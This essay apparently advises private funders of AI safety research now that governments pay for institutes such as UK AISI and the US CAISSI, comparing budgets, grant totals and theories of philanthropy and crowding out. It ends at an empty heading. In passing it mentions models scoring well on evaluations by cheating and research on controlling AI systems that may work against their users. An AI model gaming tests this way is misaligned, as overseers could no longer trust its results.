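# What private funders should do once governments fund AI safety institutes

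## Public institutes and private funders at the end of 2026

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models, studies their risks and advises the state about them. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and several other governments followed. Some have since replaced "safety" with "security" in their names, though they do much the same work.

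For years before 2023, research on the dangers of advanced AI, outside the companies building it, depended largely on a few wealthy people and the foundations they funded. Once governments began to pay for testing and research too, those donors had to ask how their own money could still be useful. The usual answers are that a donor can move faster than a ministry, back work that would get an official into trouble, pay for advocacy, bring together experts from rival countries, and support research that public programmes cannot fund or will reach late. These answers all rest on the assumption that governments have become large funders of the field, which is roughly true of Britain but much less true of the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are.

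### How the first two institutes began

The British institute grew out of a government taskforce on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, launched it as the AI Safety Institute around the time of the international AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and put more emphasis on crime and national security. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).

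The American institute is on its third name. The Biden administration set it up as the US AI Safety Institute after a 2023 executive order and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, as NIST recounts. In 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, announced plans to turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which would be industry's main point of contact in the federal government (NIST, 2025). By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" here just means artificial intelligence and is Trump's preferred term for it, as the Associated Press explained in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

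The mandate has changed along with the name. NIST's official description, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still lists testing for cyber, biological and chemical dangers near the top, but it also tasks the centre with guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". A donor who hopes for stricter rules abroad would be at odds with CAISSI on that point, though the two would agree on the need for good tests.

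### What an institute does, and what a donor lacks

Most of the work is testing. Staff try to find out whether a model could help someone break into a computer network or make a dangerous pathogen, and how easily a user can get round its safeguards. Some of this happens before release. The US institute signed its first agreements with developers under Biden, and in May 2026 the government added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI so that officials could examine powerful models before they reached the market, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). CAISSI has also evaluated already released Chinese models whose files anyone can download, including DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 after its release in June.

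Methods for testing AI models are less settled than an outsider might expect. A model can get a good score on a task by cheating, a problem CAISSI's researchers have written about on their blog. Evaluators also have to decide what they can infer from a score on a few hundred questions about everything else the model might do, and NIST argues that they should state the statistical model behind their analysis. CAISSI lost two directors in 2026 and stopped publishing its reports on how particular systems perform, but it still publishes guidance on testing methods. One current draft deals with "uplift", the extra ability a person gains at a task with an AI's help, and is open for public comment until 22 February 2027.

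Institutes also fund outside research, the British one more than the American. Soon after its renaming, UK AISI opened a £5 million fund with grants of up to £200,000 a project, which SC Magazine UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund* described as open to questions such as misuse of AI. It has since joined other governments and private donors in a bigger scheme, the Alignment Project. Finally, institutes advise governments. UK AISI exists to help governments understand what advanced AI can do, and it reports to ministers. CAISI develops evaluation methods with the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and with the intelligence agencies. It has also agreed with the General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing, to support evaluations of AI that agencies are considering buying.

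A foundation could pay for most of the activities in the last three paragraphs. What it would struggle to obtain is the institute's position.

The US government has moved ahead of private evaluators in access to unreleased models, although the formal difference is small. CAISSI's agreements are voluntary, and a company may open its models to a private evaluator on the same terms. An executive order of 2 June 2026 led to a voluntary framework for federal review of frontier models. In a letter of 9 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) objected that the government was getting priority access to such models through a confidential process. The White House had gone through the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others in August but declined to publish it, as Nolan (2026) noted in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs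 aren't happy*. Privately funded testers therefore lack this access and cannot read the terms on which others have it, which makes it hard for them to know what the government has already checked.

Access to classified information is a second advantage, but a limited one, because the evaluations CAISSI leads are unclassified. Its partners in defence and intelligence can still use what they know about weapons and foreign hacking to help choose what to test for. A non-profit laboratory testing whether a model helps with biological weapons has to work from the open literature.

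Public institutes also have official standing. UK AISI and CAISSI have run joint tests, and both belong to a network of public institutes now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. Practices published by the network have the backing of its member governments, while a charity that publishes a better one may still have to persuade each government separately. Private groups are not entirely excluded, since CAISSI has signed a joint research agreement with OpenMined, an American non-profit, but under that agreement the government decides whom to let in.

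### Other public bodies and the September accord

The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, is a regulator. It enforces the duties that the EU's AI Act places on developers of general-purpose models, whereas UK AISI and US CAISI rely on companies' consent. Canada, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and, most recently, Australia have set up institutes that more closely resemble the UK's.

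In September 2026, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord in which the companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord created no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), and by early November the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies.

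### Public budgets

People often quote different kinds of American budget figures as if they were the same. The president requests a sum. Congress may pass an authorisation, which permits a programme and suggests how much it should get. Only an appropriation, a separate law for each fiscal year, supplies the money, and the committees' explanatory statements direct how an agency should divide it. The US fiscal year begins in October and is named for the year in which it ends, while the British one begins in April.

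For fiscal 2026, the congressional statement set aside at least $55 million for AI research and measurement at NIST, including up to $10 million for CAISSI (Federal Budget IQ, *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill*). The president asked for far more for fiscal 2027, according to *NIST Budget Update*, the slides that Gates and Szakal (2026) presented for the agency. A House committee approved a bill on CAISSI's long-term funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The Senate's appropriators released their own proposal in November (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*). The British figures come from DSIT's spending plans (2025).

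| Body | Period | Amount | Kind of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | 2025/26 | £66 million | Allocation | DSIT |
| UK AISI | Each year, 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £60 million | Plan | DSIT |
| CAISSI | Fiscal 2026 | Up to $10 million | Appropriation | Federal Budget IQ |
| All AI research and measurement at NIST, including CAISSI | Fiscal 2026 | At least $55 million | Appropriation | Federal Budget IQ |
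| CAISSI | Fiscal 2027 | $28 million | President's request | Gates and Szakal |
| CAISSI | Each year, fiscal 2027 to 2032 | $20 million | Authorisation bill, through committee in June 2026 | Roll Call |
| NIST as a whole | Fiscal 2027 | $1.1 billion | Senate committee's bill; the summary has no separate CAISSI figure | Senate Appropriations Committee |

The Associated Press report on ABC News put CAISSI's $10 million at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. That implies a British budget of about $80 million, which is consistent with £60 million at about $1.33 to the pound.

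Nobody in the American debate seems to think $10 million is the right amount. The House science committee voted unanimously for the authorisation bill, which would also give CAISSI a basis in statute and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The bill's sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, called its $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million a year, but withdrew it, conceding that no one could yet say how much the centre needs. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted a higher figure. In April, ARI and 25 other organisations, a mix of non-profits, universities and companies such as Workday, had asked House appropriators to raise funding for both NIST and CAISSI (ARI, 2026). OpenAI, whose models CAISSI is responsible for testing, has also called for more money.

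All this support had produced little money by the start of December. The president's request would raise CAISSI's funding from $11 million to $28 million (NIST's budget office starts from a slightly higher base than the congressional statement) and pay for testing on cyber, chemical and biological threats, and for analysis of China's leading models. But the same plan would cut NIST as a whole from about $1.18 billion to $854 million, excluding projects picked by members of Congress. The House's draft had $1.03 billion for the agency on the same basis. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its bills only on 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year they were meant to fund. A stopgap law was funding agencies until 11 December, and the final sums were still under negotiation, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations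 Bills*. Stopgap laws generally hold spending near the previous year's rate, so $10 million remains the realistic figure for CAISSI until Congress settles on another.

The British budget is larger and far more predictable, and predictability may matter as much as size to an employer of scarce specialists. DSIT describes the £60 million as enough to maintain current operations, but four years at a flat £60 million means a slow cut after inflation. Over the same years, the department plans to increase funding for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public funder of high-risk research, from £184 million to £400 million. Only part of that money goes to AI-related work, but it gives the British government a second way to fund safety research, outside UK AISI.

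### Private funders

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest private funder. It began as Open Philanthropy, a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The couple still supply most of its money. In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the head of its grantmaking on those subjects reports that it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and field-building (training and other work that brings people into the field). It was on track to pass $1 billion in 2026 and committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

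The other funders vary widely. Longview Philanthropy mostly advises rich donors, and most of the money it moves is theirs. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes the wealth of Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype. Macroscopic is a Swiss non-profit that also gives to animal welfare. Schmidt Sciences, which Eric and Wendy Schmidt fund, supports academic research, much of it on AI in general and only some on safety. The newcomer is the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit whose wealth is a large stake in OpenAI.

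| Funder | 2025 | 2026 | Basis for the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | Over $1 billion | Its own projection |
| Longview Philanthropy | Over $60 million | About $350 million (estimate) | First half of the year, doubled |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | About $250 million (estimate) | Grants announced by the summer, and a plan to give $1 billion across all causes |
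| Macroscopic | About $30 million (estimate) | $100 million | Its stated plan, which may include other causes |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | About $35 million | $20–40 million | Its stated plan |
| Schmidt Sciences | About $10 million | About $20 million (estimate) | No published total |

Several smaller funds, such as Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund, give out a few million dollars a year, often to individuals.

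If the estimates are roughly right, Coefficient Giving's share of the six funders' total fell from about 70 per cent in 2025 to under 60 per cent in 2026, even though its own giving nearly tripled. That would be a real change in a field where people have long worried about depending on one donor. But the estimates are uncertain. Doubling half a year's giving assumes that the second half resembles the first, and large gifts arrive unevenly. The OpenAI Foundation's figure is for what it calls AI resilience, which includes biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people as well as the safety of models. Some money may also be counted twice, because funders give to and through one another.

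Even Coefficient Giving's total depends on what one counts. The grants it has published for 2025 under its two most relevant funds add up to around $400 million, compared with the $351 million in its own statement, which covers a different set of work. Neither figure includes its biosecurity grants, which total more than $150 million so far in 2026. None of these totals includes what frontier developers spend on their own safety teams.

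Commitments also can't be compared directly with annual spending. When Coefficient Giving approves a three-year grant, the whole sum counts toward that year's total, while CAISSI's $10 million has to be appropriated every year and is spent roughly within that year. It is therefore wrong to divide $1 billion by $10 million and conclude that private donors outspend the American institute a hundred to one.

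Grants whose length is public allow a fairer comparison. Redwood Research, a non-profit laboratory that studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be working against their users, is to receive more than $70 million over two years, or at least $35 million a year. Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI progress, is to receive $68 million over three years, or just under $23 million a year. A single donor will therefore give each non-profit more than twice CAISSI's budget on a yearly basis. Coefficient Giving has also approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving for alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend), but it does not say how many years the money is meant to last.

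The total can be corrected the same way. If Coefficient Giving's commitments for 2026 run for three years on average, which is probably an overestimate, they still come to more than $330 million a year. That is about four times UK AISI's budget, over thirty times CAISI's, and about six times the whole $55 million for AI at NIST. If Congress had enacted the $100 million that Obernolte floated and then withdrew, Coefficient Giving would still be spending three times as much as CAISI. The ratios would shrink further if they included National Science Foundation and military research grants for work on the reliability of AI, but it is hard to say by how much because those agencies do not sort their grants that way.

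The assumption behind the original question, that the state takes over the main expense and donors look for gaps around it, fits Britain fairly well and the United States badly. The US government has agreements, official standing and a small staff, but it has left most of the independent research to private funders. American donors can therefore do more than fill gaps, and could pay for large parts of what a public institute would ordinarily do. Money may not be what limits them, however. Coefficient Giving names staff time as the main limit on its work, and no grant, however large, would give its grantees CAISSI's place in the federal review of unreleased models.

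## What comparative advantage means for a funder

An American donor who could do some of a public institute's work better than the institute shouldn't necessarily do it. Economists usually analyze such choices using comparative advantage, an idea that goes back to a book David Ricardo published in 1817. Ricardo's point, as Boudreaux explains in *Comparative Advantage*, is that how much someone can produce matters less than how good they are at producing one thing relative to another.

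A funder has a comparative advantage in some kind of work if it gives up less other work to do it than another funder would. In Boudreaux's example, two people live on an island. In a month, Ann can catch 200 fish or gather 100 bunches of bananas, while Bob can manage only 50 of either. Ann is better at both, but she gives up two fish for each bunch of bananas she gathers, while Bob gives up only one. Bob should therefore gather bananas and Ann should mostly fish. Compared with each splitting their time evenly, this gives them 25 more fish in total and just as many bananas. According to Econlib, someone can be completely unskilled at a job and still have a comparative advantage in it.

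### Absolute advantage, neglectedness and additionality

Ann has an absolute advantage in both goods, which means only that she gets more of each from the same effort. Foundations often claim something similar when they describe themselves as leaner than a ministry. They may well be right, but a funder that is better at everything still has to choose how to spend a limited budget.

Neglectedness differs from comparative advantage because it depends on how little other people are spending on a problem, not on the funder's own abilities. Oesterheld (2020) compares several definitions in use, including the number of people or dollars already devoted to a problem, and argues that such measures matter only as stand-ins for what more effort would achieve. The usual reasoning is that earlier funders have already taken the best projects in a crowded field. That is a fair first guess, but a field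 may be empty because nothing in it works, and some projects achieve very little until they are large. A testing laboratory with half the computing power it needs, for example, may be useless.

Additionality is the difference between the world with a grant and the world without it. The British Treasury defines it as a real increase in social value that would not otherwise have occurred, as quoted in Designing Buildings' *Additionality of built developments*. British officials adjust the reported results of the country's climate aid for additionality to avoid overestimating them, according to the government's *International Climate Finance supplementary guidance* (2025). A foundation can have a clear comparative advantage in a line of work and still add nothing with a particular grant if another donor would have paid for the same thing.

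Donors who do think about additionality often stop one step too early. They subtract what would have happened anyway and forget that the other funder now has money to spare. 80,000 Hours' *Doing good together*, an article by a careers advice charity, puts the missing term back:

Added value = value of the work − the part that would have happened anyway + value of the resources it frees

Suppose a foundation pays for a testing programme worth 10 units, and there was a 60 per cent chance that an institute would otherwise have paid for it. The foundation should subtract 6 units for that chance. But in those cases the grant also frees the institute's money. If the institute would spend it on something worth 5 units to the foundation, that adds back 3 units (60 per cent of 5), and the grant is worth 7. If the institute would have to return the money to the treasury at the end of the year, the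 grant is worth 4. 80,000 Hours advises ignoring the value of the freed money when the other party doesn't share the donor's aims. Economists call the displacement of public and private money by each other crowding out, and how often it happens is an empirical question.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are also invented. A foundation and an AI safety institute can each pay for tests of AI models and for expert dialogues, which are meetings between specialists from rival countries.

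| | Tests for $1 million | Or dialogues for $1 million | Cost of one dialogue | Cost of one test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation | 12 | 6 | 2 tests | 1/2 of a dialogue |
| Institute | 10 | 2 | 5 tests | 1/5 of a dialogue |

The foundation is only slightly better than the institute at testing but three times as good at dialogues, perhaps because foreign experts are warier of an invitation from a government. For each dialogue it holds, the foundation gives up two tests, while the institute gives up five. The foundation therefore has the comparative advantage in dialogues, and the institute has it in testing even though it is worse at testing than the foundation.

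If the foundation and the institute each have $1 million and split it evenly between tests and dialogues, the foundation produces 6 tests and 3 dialogues and the institute produces 5 tests and 1 dialogue, for a total of 11 tests and 4 dialogues. If the institute instead spends all its money on tests, and the foundation spends one-twelfth of its money on tests and the rest on dialogues, they produce 11 tests and 5.5 dialogues. They gain 1.5 dialogues with the same total spending and without either becoming more efficient.

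Giving testing to whoever tests best would be a mistake here. If the foundation only tests and the institute only holds dialogues, they complete 12 tests and 2 dialogues in total, which is one more test but three and a half fewer dialogues than under the better plan.

Comparative advantage doesn't determine how many tests and dialogues the world needs. If a dialogue is worth less than two tests, both organisations should spend everything on testing. If it is worth more than five tests, both should hold dialogues, even though the institute is so bad at them. Complete specialisation makes sense only if a dialogue is worth between two and five tests. *Comparative advantage in the talent market* makes the same point about people who campaign against factory farming. A biologist with experience as an activist would normally do best to research meat replacements and leave the campaigning to others,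 but not if the movement has plenty of researchers and hardly any activists.

### When the assumptions fail

Suppose the foundation counts on the institute to do the testing, and then a new minister closes the testing programme. If the foundation carries on as planned, there will be 1 test and 5.5 dialogues. It could instead produce 4 of each, or 11 tests and half a dialogue. With no partner left to share the work, comparative advantage has no bearing on the choice, and the best option depends entirely on how much another test is worth compared with another dialogue.

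The institute may also keep its money but spend it in a way the foundation thinks is bad. Suppose it insists on putting the whole million into dialogues for prestige. The foundation can then get back to 11 tests only by spending eleven-twelfths of its own budget on them, for a total of 11 tests and 2.5 dialogues. That might be the right choice, even though testing is not the foundation's comparative advantage. 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* describes a similar case, in which Carlie and Dave are choosing between two jobs that each have room for one person. Carlie would achieve 7 units in outreach and 2 in research, so Carlie should do outreach. But if Dave will take the outreach job regardless, Carlie should do research, since 2 units are better than none.

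A donor should therefore plan around what the institute will probably do, even if an ideal division of labour would assign it something else. There is also a case for keeping some private testing going where the institute does it more cheaply, because a donor can't assemble a team of evaluators in the month after a programme closes. This worry is plausible now that CAISSI has stopped publishing its reports on particular systems, since a test with secret results is not much more useful to outside researchers than no test.

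The advice also depends on the relative size of the two budgets, which were equal in the example. In the next table, the institute's budget stays at $1 million while the foundation's grows.

| Foundation's budget | Both split evenly | Institute only tests, foundation does the rest | Gain in dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 11 tests, 4 dialogues | 11 tests, 5.5 dialogues | 38% |
| $4 million | 29 tests, 13 dialogues | 29 tests, 14.5 dialogues | 12% |
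| $30 million | 185 tests, 91 dialogues | 185 tests, 92.5 dialogues | 1.6% |
| $100 million | 605 tests, 301 dialogues | 605 tests, 302.5 dialogues | 0.5% |

The gain is one and a half dialogues in every row. All of it comes from the institute giving up its one dialogue to run five more tests, which saves the foundation enough money to fund two and a half dialogues. The gain doesn't grow with the foundation's budget because the institute has only one dialogue to give up.

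The donor in the $4 million row is close to Coefficient Giving's actual size relative to UK AISI, and the donor in the $30 million row is close to its size relative to CAISI. If the real rates were anything like the invented ones, dividing the work with the British institute would be worthwhile for a donor, but the benefit would almost disappear in the United States. American donors would have to decide how much testing there should be and then pay for most of it. If a foundation a hundred times the institute's size took comparative advantage to mean "leave testing to the government", the total output would be 600 dialogues and 10 tests. The institute should run tests in every row.

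The fixed rates in the example also become implausible at this scale. There are only so many experts worth inviting, and the three-hundredth dialogue would surely achieve less than the third. 80,000 Hours similarly guesses that the first $10 million spent on alignment research would do more good than an increase from $100 million to $110 million. Some kinds of work also depend on each other. Experts from two countries may have little to discuss until somebody has tested the models they are worried about. Both considerations give a very large funder reason to pay for many kinds of work at once, including some in which it has no particular advantage.

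The example also assumed that a test is equally useful whoever runs it. On Boudreaux's island, it doesn't matter if Ann and Bob have different tastes, because Bob trades bananas for fish at a rate that suits both. A foundation and an institute seldom have a similar way to trade. If the foundation cares most about people losing control of AI systems, and the institute mostly examines Chinese models and the risk of cyberattacks, only some of the institute's tests are useful to the foundation.

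Suppose half of the institute's tests are useful. Its million then buys 5 useful tests or 2 dialogues, so it gives up 2.5 useful tests for each dialogue, barely more than the 2 the foundation gives up. If fewer than 40 per cent of the institute's tests are useful, the foundation has the comparative advantage in testing, because it gives up fewer dialogues for each useful test. A donor should therefore look closely at what an institute tests for before deciding not to fund testing itself.

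Funders with different aims can still bargain. In 80,000 Hours' example, one option is worth 10 units to you and 30 to everyone else, while another is worth 11 to you and 10 to them. 80,000 Hours recommends the first, partly because others may return the favour and partly because their strong preference is some evidence that you have undervalued it. A foundation might follow that advice by paying a grantee to release its testing software in a form that government staff can use. It should be more careful about expecting a favour in return, since officials can't promise how their successors will spend public money.

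### Older theories of private giving

The worked example was based on the assumption that foundations and governments are good at different things. Long before AI safety was a field, scholars had tried to explain why this might be true. Their theories were mostly about hospitals, schools and welfare, and some apply to AI safety better than others.

Burton Weisbrod's 1975 theory starts with public goods, such as clean air, which everybody can enjoy whether or not they helped to pay. Businesses supply too little of them because customers can wait for somebody else to pay. Governments can tax people to provide them, but politicians who want to win elections supply what the median voter wants, meaning the voter in the middle of the range of opinion. People who want more than that, or something different, have to pay for it through charities. On this view, a rich person who worries about AI far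 more than the average voter is an ordinary donor meeting a demand that majority politics leaves unmet.

Weisbrod's theory implies that charities should be most common where governments spend little. Salamon and Toepler (2015), in *Government–Nonprofit Cooperation*, object that charities and government spending usually occur together. By the late 1980s, American non-profits were getting about four times as much from government as from private giving. Paarlberg and Zuhlke, in *Revisiting the Theory of Government Failure in the Face of Heterogeneous Demands*, tested a version of the theory in which more diverse places have less government funding and therefore more non-profits. They found instead that diversity was associated with larger government, and larger government with a larger non-profit sector. Other tests have been more favourable to Weisbrod's theory, which is hard to refute because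 every society is diverse in some respect.

In any case, it fits the American institute poorly, because no majority has outvoted a worried minority over CAISI's budget. A donor who fills the gap in that budget is making up for a slow budget process, which may eventually catch up. A gap that reflected what most voters want would probably last much longer.

Lester Salamon reversed Weisbrod's order of events. He argued that charities usually come first, because a few determined people can start one, whereas a government has to gather information, persuade officials, pass a law and set up a programme. Charities then tend to fall short in four ways. They can't raise enough money ("insufficiency"), they favour particular groups or places ("particularism"), they give help as a gift rather than a right ("paternalism"), and they rely heavily on amateurs. Governments can correct for these weaknesses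 by taxing, spreading help more evenly, turning benefits into rights and setting professional standards. Salamon therefore favours a partnership in which the state pays for much of the work and charities carry it out.

Salamon's list of weaknesses in private giving only partly fits AI safety. Insufficiency is hardly the problem in the United States, and amateurism doesn't describe a laboratory like Redwood Research. Particularism is much easier to see, since a few donors' views about which dangers matter most have a large influence on what researchers study. Some economists reject the partnership between government and voluntary groups altogether. Peter Boettke and David Prychitko, of the free-market Austrian school, argued in Conversations on Philanthropy (2004) that voluntary groups should be kept separate from government money. Their objection has some force for AI testing, because an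 evaluator that depends on government contracts may hesitate to publish a result the government dislikes. Salamon's model is also mainly about services, such as a clinic that a ministry pays a charity to run. It offers little guidance on advocacy, which a ministry is unlikely to fund when the campaign is against the ministry itself.

Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, has defended foundations on different grounds. In a 2013 essay, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Rob Reich on philanthropy and what foundations are good for* (2013), he made a "pluralism" argument, that foundations keep the state from being the only judge of what counts as a public good. He also made a "discovery" argument, which is more useful here and which he later set out at length in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. Even a government that knows what it wants often doesn't know how to get it, so somebody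 has to run experiments, some of which will fail. Voters punish politicians for wasting money, and investors want results soon. A foundation answers to neither, so it can wait decades for a result and survive a failure.

In *Repugnant to the Very Idea of a Democratic Society?*, Reich argues that a foundation's successful projects should "audition" for public money instead of being run by the foundation forever. Andrew Carnegie's libraries did this. He helped to build more than 1,500 of them between 1911 and 1917, usually on condition that the town put in about 10 per cent a year, and towns later took over the full cost. Reich suggests that this role might justify foundations, which otherwise answer to almost nobody. The equivalent in AI safety would be a testing method that a charity develops and a public institute then adopts.

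The main objection is that real foundations are timid. Reich admits this, and quotes critics of foundations going back to a 1949 article called "Timid Billions". Governments are not always as cautious as the argument requires, either. Reich acknowledges that they fund basic research with uncertain results, and Britain has an agency for high-risk projects. The argument about long horizons also needs adjusting for a field that changes every few months. Boston Review's *Perpetual Giving Machines*, a reply to Reich, grants that foundations should outlast elections and business cycles but denies that they need to live forever. Even a decade is a long time for most AI work, so a donor's freedom to risk failure matters more here than its ability to wait for results.

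Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, built an approach to grantmaking around that freedom in 2016 and called it "hits-based giving". A funder accepts that most of its grants may achieve nothing, as long as the few successes are large enough to make up for the rest. Ten grants of $1 million, of which nine achieve nothing and one does $20 million worth of good, are better than ten safe grants that each do $1.5 million worth. Karnofsky's examples include the Rockefeller Foundation's crop research, which helped bring about the Green Revolution in farming, and Katharine McCormick, the main private backer of early research on the contraceptive pill.

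Examples like these are picked in hindsight from the bets that succeeded. To judge the strategy, one would also need to know how many similar bets came to nothing. The post *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* offered $1,500 to anyone who would carry out a study to find out. Without that figure, a long run of failures doesn't show whether a bold funder has good or bad judgement, because one would expect it in either case. Failures can also do harm. If one of the nine failed grants does $15 million worth of damage, say by publicising a dangerous technique, the ten grants together do only $5 million worth of good for the $10 million they cost. Such harm is a real possibility in AI safety, which is a reason to look at a grant's worst plausible outcome as well as its best.

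### Four obstacles, and whether donors share them

Arguments for private funding of AI safety often go straight from a government's weakness to a donor's duty. Founders Pledge's *New research and recommendations on Advanced AI*, from an organisation that advises entrepreneurs on giving, describes governments as short of resources, ill-equipped and vulnerable to capture by big technology companies, and concludes that philanthropists "can and must step in". The weaknesses may be real. What the argument leaves out is any reason to think that philanthropists don't have the same ones. (One of its own recommendations is to improve governments' capacity, which is a sensible response to a weakness that donors can't make up for themselves.)

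A more careful donor would first ask what keeps a government from doing a given piece of work well. The law may forbid the work, as it forbids American agencies to use their funds to lobby Congress. The government may be unwilling because the work would embarrass a minister or annoy an ally. It may be slow because it has to wait for a budget to be approved and for staff to get security clearances. Or it may have a conflict of interest. For example, an agency that has to promote a country's AI industry is not well placed to judge how dangerous that industry's products are.

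These obstacles would produce differences like those in the worked example. An institute that can't or won't hold dialogues gets none for its million, however many tests it gives up. A slow institute gets fewer results each year for the same money. A compromised one may run all ten tests, of which outsiders can trust only four.

The donor then has to ask whether it is free of the same obstacle. American charities also face limits on lobbying, though looser ones. A foundation may be just as unwilling as a ministry to anger the White House. A private funder that is short of staff, as Coefficient Giving is, can be slow. The OpenAI Foundation has a stake in OpenAI, so it would be an odd choice to pay for an independent test of that company's models, even if the grant were fair. The answer can differ between two donors looking at the same project, and it can change when a government changes.

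If nothing prevents the government from funding a project, a donor should be suspicious of its own grant for it. Karnofsky warned that when work seems to suit another funder, a donor who pays for it may only be acting a little sooner than that funder would have, or may be paying for something that funder turned down for good reason. If an obstacle prevents the government from funding the work but doesn't affect the donor, the work is plausibly something a private funder should support, provided it is worth the money.

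## Whether public money replaces private money

How much a grant adds depends partly on how other funders react to it, and the worked examples assumed a reaction. Most research on crowding out studies donors who give less to a charity once a government supports it, but a government can also spend less on something because donors already pay for it. AI safety organizations also compete for staff. If an institute and a private laboratory want the same few specialists, a bigger budget for one may mostly move people out of the other.

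### When a government supports a charity

In the simplest theory, public money replaces private money completely. If taxpayers care only about how much a food bank has to spend, and the government taxes them to give it $1,000, they will cut their own gifts by $1,000. But real donors also give because they enjoy it or because somebody asked, and few follow a charity's accounts.

In *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?*, Andreoni and Payne (2011) tested whether government grants reduce private donations, using the tax returns of 8,062 American charities, mostly social services, from 1985 to 2002. Officials and donors both give more after a hurricane, so grants and donations can rise together even if each grant deters some donors. A simple comparison in their data shows no crowding out. To avoid this problem, they used only the changes in grants that they could predict from the seniority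 of a state's members of Congress, which affects the flow of federal money but presumably not people's generosity. By this measure, each extra dollar of grants reduced a charity's donations by about 75 cents.

Most of that loss came from charities cutting their fundraising. After a $1,000 grant, the average charity spent $137 less on fundraising. Each dollar of fundraising had been bringing in more than five, so the cut reduced gifts by $772. Apart from that, donors gave about $45 more, perhaps because they took the grant as a sign of quality. Donations fell by $727 overall, and the charity ended up only $410 better off, including what it saved on fundraising. When Andreoni and Payne changed which kinds of charity they counted, donors sometimes gave less in response to the grant itself, but reduced fundraising still explained at least 70 per cent of the loss.

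The 75 per cent figure is rough, with a margin of error from about 18 to 134 per cent, and congressional seniority predicts grants only weakly. Results elsewhere vary widely. *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?* (Andreoni 2019) puts crowding out close to 100 per cent in Canada but describes the opposite in Britain. There, Andreoni, Payne and Sarah Smith used more than 5,000 applications for National Lottery grants to compare winners with losers that had similar scores. The winners' total income rose and stayed higher after the year of the award, most clearly at charities with incomes under £1 million. *Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations?*, a literature review from IZA World of Labor, concludes that crowding out is usually small or incomplete outside the laboratory.

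One likely reason for the British result is that lottery applicants usually asked for money for a distinct new activity. A charity that takes on a new project still has to raise money for its existing work, whereas help with ordinary running costs lets it fundraise less. *The extent to which government grants to nonprofit organizations crowd-out or crowd-in* (Gayle, 2024) also finds that charities competing for the same donors lose less through reduced fundraising. Safety organisations mostly apply for project grants and compete hard for a few donors, so both factors suggest less crowding out than the American average.

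### A field with a few large donors

The main cause of crowding out in the American study, that charities cut back on fundraising after receiving public grants, hardly applies to AI safety laboratories. Food banks and shelters depend on appeals to many people who know little about their finances. A safety laboratory has no such fundraising events to cut, and may rely on four or five important donors, each with staff who read its budget.

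However, large donors may react more strongly than small ones. Andreoni and Payne (2013), in *Crowding Oot*, used records from over 13,000 Canadian charities that separated individual gifts from money given by foundations and other charities. Government grants encouraged individuals to give directly, but the institutions cut back, and their cuts made up about a third of all the crowding out. Andreoni and Payne explain that a foundation already knows how good the charity is, so all it learns from the grant is that its own money now matters less there. This explanation fits a funder like Coefficient Giving rather well.

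But money that one charity loses may stay in the field. Suppose a foundation gives a laboratory £1 million a year, the government adds £400,000, and the foundation then cuts its own grant by £300,000. The laboratory's accounts would show 75 per cent crowding out. If the foundation spends the £300,000 on another safety team, though, the field has gained the full £400,000. Studies that follow one charity at a time can't show whether a donor did this or spent the money outside the field. For AI safety, the useful question is therefore where a large donor's money goes next. Most of the donors described earlier have committed theirs to the field or to similar causes.

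A public grant can bring in private money. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) explains that many of the funder's top grantees want only a minority of their income to come from a single source such as Good Ventures, the foundation of Tuna and Moskovitz. If a group limits Good Ventures to half of its budget, every extra dollar from another source lets it accept one more from Good Ventures. Presumably that other source could be a government. The effect disappears once a group has as much money as it can use.

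### When donors pay first

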